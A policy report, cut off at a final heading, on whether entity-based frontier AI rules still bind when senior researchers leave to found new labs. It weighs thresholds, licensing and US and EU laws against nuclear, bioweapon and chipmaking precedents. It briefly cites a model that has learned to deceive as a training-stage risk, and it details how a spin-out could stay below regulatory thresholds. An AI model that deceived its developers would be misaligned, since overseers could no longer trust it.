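# Researcher mobility and entity-based AI rules: do obligations on developers survive when their researchers leave?

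## What are entity-based AI rules, and how could researchers' moves undermine them?

Entity-based AI rules place legal duties on an organisation because of what it is or does, such as spending heavily on AI research. Other AI rules apply to a single model or a particular use of one. A rule's threshold is the measurable condition that makes it apply. A company that meets the threshold is a covered developer, and one that falls below it, has no licence or is in a non-participating country is an uncovered developer. Most entity-based proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which only a few companies can afford to build.

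The researchers who know how to build those systems can leave to join a rival, start a company or move abroad, while the duties stay with their old employer. How much this matters depends on what regulating developers is meant to achieve.

### Models, uses or developers

A legislature that wants to reduce the risks of frontier AI can regulate models, uses or developers. Model-based rules usually depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Use-based rules apply to anyone who uses AI in a sensitive setting such as hiring or lending. Entity-based rules apply to the developer's activities as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a detailed case for them.

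Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument against model-based rules starts from SB 1047, a Californian bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a question before answering and does better when it has more computing power for doing so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Counting operations is also awkward. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computing power it used to generate synthetic training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a model that stays under the threshold by using a more efficient design that a covered model helped to discover. Ball and Ramakrishnan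 accept that a statute could settle each of these questions, but they expect different US states to settle them differently and developers to arrange their training runs accordingly. They also don't favour a trigger that refers directly to dangerous behaviour, because a developer that becomes regulated on finding such behaviour has a reason not to look for it.

Use-based rules have a different weakness. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. But the risks most specific to frontier AI, such as a model that has learned to deceive, arise during training. Users have little chance of detecting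 these risks and may be harmed by them.

The case for regulating developers rests on a comparison with banks. A drug does not normally become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a safe financial product can turn risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so US law regulates much of finance and insurance firm by firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking. They add that some of the dangers lie outside any model, such as a foreign state stealing a powerful unpublished training method or an insider sabotaging the systems a company relies on for safety.

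That last argument also applies to researchers who leave. If an unpublished method is dangerous enough for the law to make a company guard it, it is presumably also dangerous for a former employee to know it. But a researcher who resigns has not necessarily stolen or sabotaged anything, and the duty to guard the method belongs to the company.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, advises against generic thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees. It argues that small organisations can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and that a headcount threshold would cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. A threshold that counts only AI research spending would largely avoid covering those huge firms. It could still miss small organisations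 that build risky models, and a company founded by experienced researchers is an obvious candidate to be the next one.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) commented on a draft of that report for the Institute for Law & AI in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. For the time being, they preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds. They suggested judging any threshold partly by how hard it is to circumvent, and thought a training compute threshold would be hard to evade, although they conceded that smaller models derived from large ones pose a real difficulty. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, proposed defining frontier models by their capabilities rather than by fixed numbers. The Californian and New York laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, according to CSIS's *Toward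 a Federal Framework*.

### A threshold of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory wording that defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of building a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or add a compute test.

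A high threshold appeals to them because it spares start-ups the cost of compliance and keeps the government's few technical experts focused on the companies that matter most. They estimate that there are five to ten such companies in the United States.

A researcher who leaves a large company after directing a billion-dollar project there does not meet this definition as an "individual", because the test is what the individual spends, and that money was the company's. The reference to planned spending is more useful, because a company in its first year has no previous year to count but can still meet the spending threshold based on its budget.

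As to what a covered developer would have to do, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range and endorse no point on it:

- At the light end, a developer would disclose how it trains and tests its systems, how it watches for insider threats, and when a system shows a dangerous new capability.
- In the middle, it would adopt procedures for managing risk and might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent safety auditors before risky decisions.
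- At the heavy end, it would face something like nuclear regulation, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and compulsory training for operators.

Only the strictest entity-based rules apply to researchers personally, by requiring clearances and training, and even these requirements are conditions of working at the site. A former employee who now works somewhere unregulated no longer needs the clearance.

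### The two objections Ball and Ramakrishnan answer

One objection to a spending threshold is that a developer could avoid it by splitting its research spending among several companies so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with similar tactics. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for what their company does; bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies; labour law can treat nominally separate firms as a single employer; and banking regulators check whether firms are under common control. They add that such an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) closes a similar gap by defining several legal entities in formal partnership as one developer.

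These techniques are a good answer to the problem they address, but they all depend on a continuing tie between the companies through ownership, control or formal collaboration. A genuine spin-out, a new company started by people who left an existing company that does not own it, has no such tie. Its founders may be competing with their old employer, and a court would have no grounds for adding the two companies' spending together.

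The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread. Models well behind the frontier might become good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and a rule confined to the biggest spenders would then miss much of the danger. Newsom similarly warned, when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede this. They think rules for frontier developers would still be necessary, though perhaps not adequate. For the systems behind the frontier, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They mention a separate set of rules for a second tier of firms, if these were few enough to manage, and restrictions on possessing powerful models, which they regard as a serious threat to personal liberty. They are keener on spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

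Neither the splitting objection nor the proliferation objection covers independent departures. The splitting objection concerns a single company disguised as several, and the proliferation objection concerns what becomes possible for organisations that trail the leaders. Senior researchers who resign together form a separate company in good faith, and although it spends little, on the day they leave they may know as much as anyone about building the most advanced systems.

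### Licensing developers under an international agreement

Entity-based rules could also take the form of licences, with an international agreement linking the national systems. A developer would need a government's permission before a large training run, and perhaps also to operate the data centre and to release the finished model. Smith (2024) sets out these stages for a domestic scheme in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor and harmonise the national regimes, while *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes a body that certifies whole jurisdictions and leaves each state to regulate its own firms.

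Under either plan, an agreement covers some actors and not others. The same is true of more restrictive proposals, such as a draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence.

### Three kinds of move

When a researcher moves **to another covered developer**, the rules still apply to their work, because the new employer has the same duties as the old one. The difficulty is mostly for the old employer, which must keep meeting its obligations without people who understood its systems. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes every frontier organisation as taking in new talent while losing operational understanding, and finds that those who leave are disproportionately people interested in safety research. If that is right, companies often lose the staff they rely on to meet a risk-management duty. A regulator can at least see this happening, since both companies report to it.

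It would help to know how many moves are of this kind. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces job changes through a database of about 535 million employment records. In 2022, the 10% of firms that hired the most took in 73% of the people moving out of AI-related jobs, up from 56% in 2010. But the study defines AI jobs broadly by keyword, and its most central American firms include Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, which nobody would regulate as frontier developers, so these figures don't show that most researchers circulate among a few such developers. The data also stop in 2022. The study is more useful to a regulator as evidence that a fixed list of covered companies would soon be out of date. In the United States, about 73% of the most central firms in the AI network kept that position from one year to the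 next, compared with about 91% in the rest of the labour market.

**To an uncovered developer in the same country.** The state still has full authority over the company, and its own legislature created the gap by setting a threshold. The legislature could lower the threshold, but that would burden the start-ups it was meant to spare. The gap may also close by itself as the new company grows. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, as Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) notes, and Anthropic is now one of the leading developers. How much the gap matters then depends on how long the new company can do advanced work before the rules cover it, and money lets it start that work sooner. In August 2026 four former Google AI leaders founded a company called Discovery Loop. By December it had 43 people and $1.2 billion, and its investors included Alphabet, Google's parent, according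 to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). Dean, its chief executive, says that it already runs "experiments at a scale on par with much larger organizations". He is a founder describing his own company, but the sum raised makes the claim plausible.

If researchers move **to a country outside the agreement**, the height of the threshold makes no difference, because no regulator within the agreement has authority over their new company. Member states can act only on the researchers themselves, the knowledge as it crosses the border, and the goods the company buys and sells. Belfield would withhold advanced chips from states that stay out, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* would have members ban imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Chip controls could slow a new company's research. An import ban would lose the company customers, so it is a weak threat to a laboratory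 with nothing yet to sell.

The number of researchers who might make such a move is hard to judge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a finding that, as of 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds, and infers that frequent job changes carry knowledge between countries. The percentage doesn't measure where these researchers work now or where they would be willing to go.

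### Four researchers leave a company in California

An invented example lets us test the legal responses against the same facts. Four senior researchers resign from a covered developer in California. Two are US citizens, one is an Indian national with US permanent residence, and one is a Chinese national on a work visa. They start a company that their old employer does not own. The new company has raised $2 billion and has no revenue. In a variant, the four set up the company in a country outside the agreement.

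US export law classifies citizens and permanent residents as US persons and most other people as foreign persons, so the founders' nationalities put three of them in one category and one in the other.

The company's finances are fairly realistic. In *The Neolab Wild West*, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) describe multibillion-dollar investments in AI companies with no revenue and no product, although they write for a venture capital firm and have an interest in the market. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, whether the rule covered the company would depend on how fast it planned to spend. If it planned to spend $1.2 billion in the first calendar year, it would be a covered developer at once. If it kept its research spending to $900 million a year, it could work for more than two years on the money it has already raised without being covered. In the variant, it could spend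 the whole $2 billion in a year without being covered, unless the country it had moved to adopted such a rule.

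## What do researchers take with them, and what stays behind?

The four founders in the Californian example have to leave behind their old employer's property, including its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code, training data and written records of past experiments. They also lose the use of its chips and the help of its other staff. They keep what they remember and the skills they have learned.

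AI researchers know methods that their employer has never published, some of which take only a few sentences to explain. They also know the results of failed experiments, which a new company would otherwise have to pay to repeat. Experienced researchers develop a sense of which improvements to a small model will still help a large one. They also have contacts, such as engineers worth hiring, investors, and people who sell computing power. Researchers who leave to start a company still remember all of this, though trade-secret law may forbid them to use some of it.

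Other advantages are harder to carry. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets might catch up with the leaders, lists sources of gains that a frontier company may be able to keep to itself: proprietary data, secret algorithms, and innovations that suit only the company's own combination of models, hardware and supporting software. A departing researcher can give away a secret algorithm, but the data stays on the company's servers, and innovations specific to its systems are of little use elsewhere.

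Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US government could stop a frontier company from moving abroad by cutting off its access to chips and money. Individuals could still leave, but the expertise they had memorised is "probably insufficient to compete" with the companies that stayed. This judgement is made in passing, without evidence, and concerns people who have lost access to American chips, banks and investors. Founders who stay in California keep that access. Weapons programmes and the chip industry offer better evidence of what know-how is worth on its own.

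### Copying the bomb from documents and from memory

Some know-how is tacit: it is hard to write down, and people learn it mainly by working together. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence developed at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of his students. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate.

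In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design also depends on tacit knowledge, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent the bomb. A version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how the Soviet Union and Britain each tried to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

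The Soviet bomb team had documents from the American project but none of its people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. Building the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

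Britain was more like a company founded by people who have left a rival. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. Under an agreement with the Americans they had left their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, and nobody could find a way to stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their casts. Copying the bomb took five years. In 1944 British planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

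These durations don't measure tacit knowledge alone. As MacKenzie acknowledges, both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, and other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff. There is also contrary evidence. Almost every country's first nuclear test seems to have worked, whereas the first two at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed. Livermore's designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but chose not to copy its designs.

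Another experiment at Livermore provides the best evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. In 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from published sources, and a third joined them later. They had no access to classified information, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members would not reveal anything through their facial expressions. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, they had a credible design for a plutonium bomb after about three years. An experienced weapons designer told them that a bomb built to their design would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

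The experiment suggests that a few able people can work out a design without having met anyone who has built one. It doesn't show that they could have built it. The report on the project assumed a plutonium plant costing $60 million, with several hundred staff to run it. The same designer also doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of new American PhDs in their field.

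Much of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes came from handling dangerous metals and casting explosives. AI researchers have no equivalent problem, since they can buy or rent finished chips and test a change to their code straight away. The nuclear cases therefore probably overstate how long AI researchers would need to rebuild their work from memory. But later bomb programmes also benefited from knowing that both a uranium design and a plutonium design had worked, which let them put all their effort into one. AI researchers who know which expensive approach succeeded at their old company can save a new one money in the same way.

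### Biological weapons

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) made a similar argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to bioweapons*. Intangible factors, such as how well knowledge spreads within a programme, held back both small and large programmes, including those of South Africa and of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that turned to terrorism. Secrecy made this worse because people in a covert programme cannot share knowledge freely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, draws on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. According to the book, weapons development is slow and expensive, and it rarely succeeds as well as its sponsors expect, however much they spend.

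*What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) describes the standard view that scientific advances have simplified experiments that once required great skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for making many copies of a piece of DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, companies built the technique into a machine that any laboratory could buy.

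A PCR machine replaces only one skill, however, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also asks whether an organisation can get many skilled people to work together. Iraq's nuclear programme supports her argument. Before 1991 Iraq bought furnaces, presses, computer programs and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but it was still short of skilled people. MacKenzie recounts that it had no bomb after some fifteen years, although this was partly because of an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981.

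Her point about secrecy matters for AI agreements. A covert laboratory inside a member state would struggle to recruit and to share results, but a company operating openly in a country outside the agreement would not.

### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the best-known example of an employee taking dangerous know-how to another country. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), in May 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines separate out the uranium useful for reactors and bombs. Within a week Khan was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, though he had no clearance for it.

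India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his services. Later that year Urenco's Dutch partner gave him the plans of two advanced German centrifuges to translate, and left him alone with them for 16 days. In August 1975, while he was still in the Netherlands, Pakistan began buying centrifuge parts from Urenco's suppliers. His employer moved him off enrichment work in October. He left for Pakistan on 15 December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

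Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after he left. Pakistan did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s, about ten years after he left.

Khan stole blueprints, so he had more than the founders would have if they obeyed the law. But the blueprints may have been less useful than they seem. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, says that they were incomplete and inaccurate, and that Urenco had already abandoned the design. Khan did not know why the designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. Pakistan had planned to build a simpler centrifuge but dropped it in favour of the design Khan brought. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two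 years for countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves. This fits Laufer's dates, because a prototype that enriches a little uranium is far from a machine that can run reliably in large numbers.

Others think that the foreign help saved time. A report by Union Carbide, a US government contractor, concluded that even a fairly undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant but would need foreign help to do it quickly. The National Security Archive, which published the report, says this is what happened in Pakistan. The disagreement may partly be about what help Khan gave. Laufer considers Khan's knowledge of the suppliers more important than his knowledge of the technology. A list of companies willing to sell the right parts is useful whichever centrifuge a country decides to build.

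Pakistan supplied everything else. The prime minister gave Khan his own laboratory and control over enrichment, and the government paid for the parts. Khan also obtained the blueprints of a Chinese bomb in the early 1980s, but MacKenzie reports that Pakistan still needed several years to master the design. Libya later bought centrifuges and bomb plans from Khan but got much less from them. Khan said the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained people and technical know-how.

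In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that almost any state could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research programme. If he is right, people like Khan are less useful to a competent state than their reputation suggests, and of little use to an incompetent one.

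### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song is a closer match for AI researchers, because he moved between companies in a commercial industry. He joined the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 1992 and became one of its senior research directors. He left in 2009, taught in South Korea, and in 2011 joined Samsung, TSMC's main rival in making chips for other companies. Chipmakers name each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations that pack transistors more tightly. Samsung started mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in early 2015, about three and a half years after Liang arrived and a few months before TSMC's comparable chips were ready in volume. A Taiwanese court barred him in 2015 from working for Samsung until the end of that year, but Samsung had already caught up.

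In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, whose most advanced chips were then 28-nanometre. SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips about two years later. In July 2022 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, reported that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips.

It is hard to say how much of this was Liang's doing. Samsung was already one of the world's largest chipmakers and had its own researchers working on the same problem. SMIC improved faster after he came, but it also had factories, imported machines and generous support from the Chinese state. In a resignation letter in December 2020 (he ended up staying), Liang wrote that he had led the company through five generations of technology in about three years, a task that would take most companies ten. He attributed the results to the more than 2,000 engineers working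 under him. He added that SMIC could not fully develop the next generations without machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and SMIC could not get them.

Liang's new employers, which already had most of what they needed, progressed faster than Pakistan. SMIC's lead engineer probably knew as well as anyone what had to happen next, but he could not do it without the machines.

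### How much computing power AI research needs

In AI, the equivalent of those machines is a large cluster of chips. Whether a small group needs one depends on whether it wants to invent a method, check that it works at full scale, or train a leading model with it.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used to invent 36 pre-training methods found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each method, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half of the methods would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that companies use by the thousand to train frontier models. The Transformer, the design behind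 nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight older chips with a combined speed of less than a tenth of one H100. Nine methods took a negligible number of operations because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some of these still needed many chips to test.

Barnett concluded that limits on computing power would not dramatically slow the invention of better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that no known method can reliably detect a cluster as small as eight H100s.

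In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a new method's value as the ratio of the computing power an older method needs to the computing power the new one needs for the same performance. This ratio can change with the amount of computing power used. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total at this scale.

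They argue that most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, and found it about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. If the trend is extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical computing budget for a notable model in 2023, the early form of the Transformer gives a gain of about 350 times. A better rule for dividing that budget between a bigger model and more training data adds a factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the gains they can account for, on a logarithmic scale. Developers with large computing budgets have therefore gained far more from new methods than developers with small ones.

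The 350 figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the Transformers had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), tiny by current standards. The figure is also sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become an important part of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation of the pattern. Researchers may have invented methods that suit large training runs because they expected their budgets to keep growing. If so, researchers with few chips might look for methods that suit small runs, and Barnett also thinks scarcity could have this effect.

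The two studies are compatible, and the Transformer appears in both. Inventing it took little compute, and it helps most in very large training runs. The rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data took a lot of compute to discover. An influential 2020 paper gave the wrong rule, partly because its experiments were too small, and researchers found the better one by training larger models. Under the better rule, model size and the amount of data should grow in roughly equal proportion, which is easy to remember. It was published in 2022, but a company that made a similar discovery today might keep it secret. A researcher who then left would take with them, in a single sentence, the result of a great deal of computing.

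Departing researchers know about results their company never published, which makes them more productive than Barnett's figures alone would suggest. The published papers leave out failed experiments, and many leave out the larger runs that later confirmed that a method works at scale. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A group starting from nothing would have to pay to run those failed experiments itself. The four founders already know which ideas failed at their old company, and that knowledge stays useful at least until the field's methods change.

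Without a large cluster, the founders could still invent new methods and improve on what they remember. But they would find it harder to tell which ideas work at scale, and they could not train a model to match the leaders'. In Barnett's sample, the hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled in speed each year. If that continues, developing a typical method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, which a company with $2 billion could afford but four people using their savings could not.

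The founders' know-how would be most useful to an organisation that has a large cluster but lacks experienced researchers, much as Liang's was to SMIC. If the founders move abroad, the danger depends heavily on whether anyone in the new country has the necessary chips.

### When AI models do part of the research

All of this assumes that people do the research, but AI is doing a growing share of it. Infobae reported, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (post on measuring the pace of AI development, September 2026).

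Google DeepMind's figures suggest a slower change. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior executives, sounded more impressed in an interview, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

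These figures could mean that researchers' know-how is losing value. If models do most of the research, a company's strength lies in its best models and the chips to run them, and both stay behind when people leave. Remembering which experiments failed last year is also worth less if a model can repeat them cheaply. AI research skill would then be built into a product, as technicians' skill at PCR was.

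The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos needed over a thousand others to turn what they remembered into a weapon, and Liang needed his 2,000 engineers. A departing AI researcher also loses a team, but if anyone can rent models that do much of that team's work, the founders of a new company have less of it to replace.

Current evidence favours the view that small groups are becoming more capable. Google DeepMind's engineers still direct most of the work, and when they leave, they take with them their skill at deciding what to try and recognising a good result. That could change quickly, given how fast Claude's share of research at Anthropic rose in six months. How capable small groups are would then depend largely on whether the old employer sold its best research models or kept them for its own staff.

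Either way, the founders would still need chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from new methods depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that, if this is so, even much better methods would not bring arbitrarily large advances until a developer had enough computing power to exploit them. The models that do the research also need chips to run on.

Automation also makes tracking people a less effective way to police research. Scher observes that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers. A regulator that knew where every departing scientist worked could still miss research that a few of them were doing with AI models. But Scher also says that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of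 people.

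## Does a company founded by departing researchers fall under the rules?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. Under all three, the four founders' company would become a covered developer when it started training a large enough model. But the main safety duties would not apply until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The European Union's rules have no revenue test, so their main duties would apply sooner.

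### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as any person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or "intends to use", that much computing power (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

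Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering such matters as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and much faster if lives are in danger. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers.

Only a large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus on frontier regulation that centres on these frameworks, so the founders would be exempt from the duty that legislators most agree on.

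The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers, so the founders' company would break the law if it failed to report an incident but would owe no civil penalty. The whistleblower rules have more force, because an employee of any frontier developer can ask a court for an injunction and recover legal fees.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. A large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners before it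 develops or operates a frontier model in the state.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model". It has the same revenue test for large developers, who must begin audits in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

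The EU AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", whatever its developer earns. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. Once the model is on the European market, the developer must evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

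### Two years in the life of the new company

The founders have $2 billion, so they could easily afford to train a model that these laws cover. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a company might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or three months on 32,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $140 million.

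Suppose the researchers resign in January 2027 and spend nine months hiring and running small experiments. During this time they may be using what they remember from their old employer every day, but none of the three state laws applies to them, and they don't have to tell any regulator that the company exists.

In October 2027 they start a training run planned to use slightly more than 10^26 operations. The company becomes a frontier developer under California law on the first day, because the definition counts the computing power it intends to use. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, it must also notify the Commission, probably before the run starts, since by then it knows how large the run will be.

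They release the model in March 2028 and publish the short report. New York's law applies once the model is in use there, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. In Europe the company now has its full set of duties.

If the company earns $600 million during 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, two years after the founders resigned and about ten months after the release. The Illinois audit duty begins around April 1. If it earns only $400 million in 2028, it stays in the lower tier until 2030 at the earliest.

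| Rule | Before the first large run | From the start of the run | After revenue passes $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | Honest statements, incident reports, whistleblower protection; short report on release | Safety framework, risk summaries, penalties |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | None | Honest statements and incident reports; short report on release | As California, plus a statement of ownership |
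| Illinois | None | As California | As New York, plus an annual audit |
| EU AI Act (10^25 operations) | Notice, once the company knows it will pass the threshold | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security, once on the EU market | Nothing further |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No safety framework | No safety framework | Safety framework |
| ARI blueprint (proposal) | None | Full duties, once training has cost $100 million in a year | Nothing further |

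The timetable holds only if the founders want customers. A company that trained a frontier model and used it only for its own research would never have to publish California's short report, because the law requires one only when a developer releases a model. Without revenue, it would also never become a large developer, so it would not have to assess the risks of internal use, as SB 53 requires large developers to do.

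The founders could also avoid a large training run by starting from another developer's open model, whose weights anyone can download. SB 53 is more naturally read as excluding a company that adds a modest amount of training to such a model. The law counts the operations in the original training run as well as those in later changes, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power. Illinois's law is less clear on this point because it omits the words about what the developer itself has used.

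Moving abroad would not necessarily free the founders from the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets those laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 isn't explicitly limited to developers based in California. In the variant where the founders set up in a country outside an agreement, they would therefore have the same legal duties if they sold to Californians, though a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. They would have no such duties if they sold only elsewhere or kept the model to themselves.

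### The rule New York replaced

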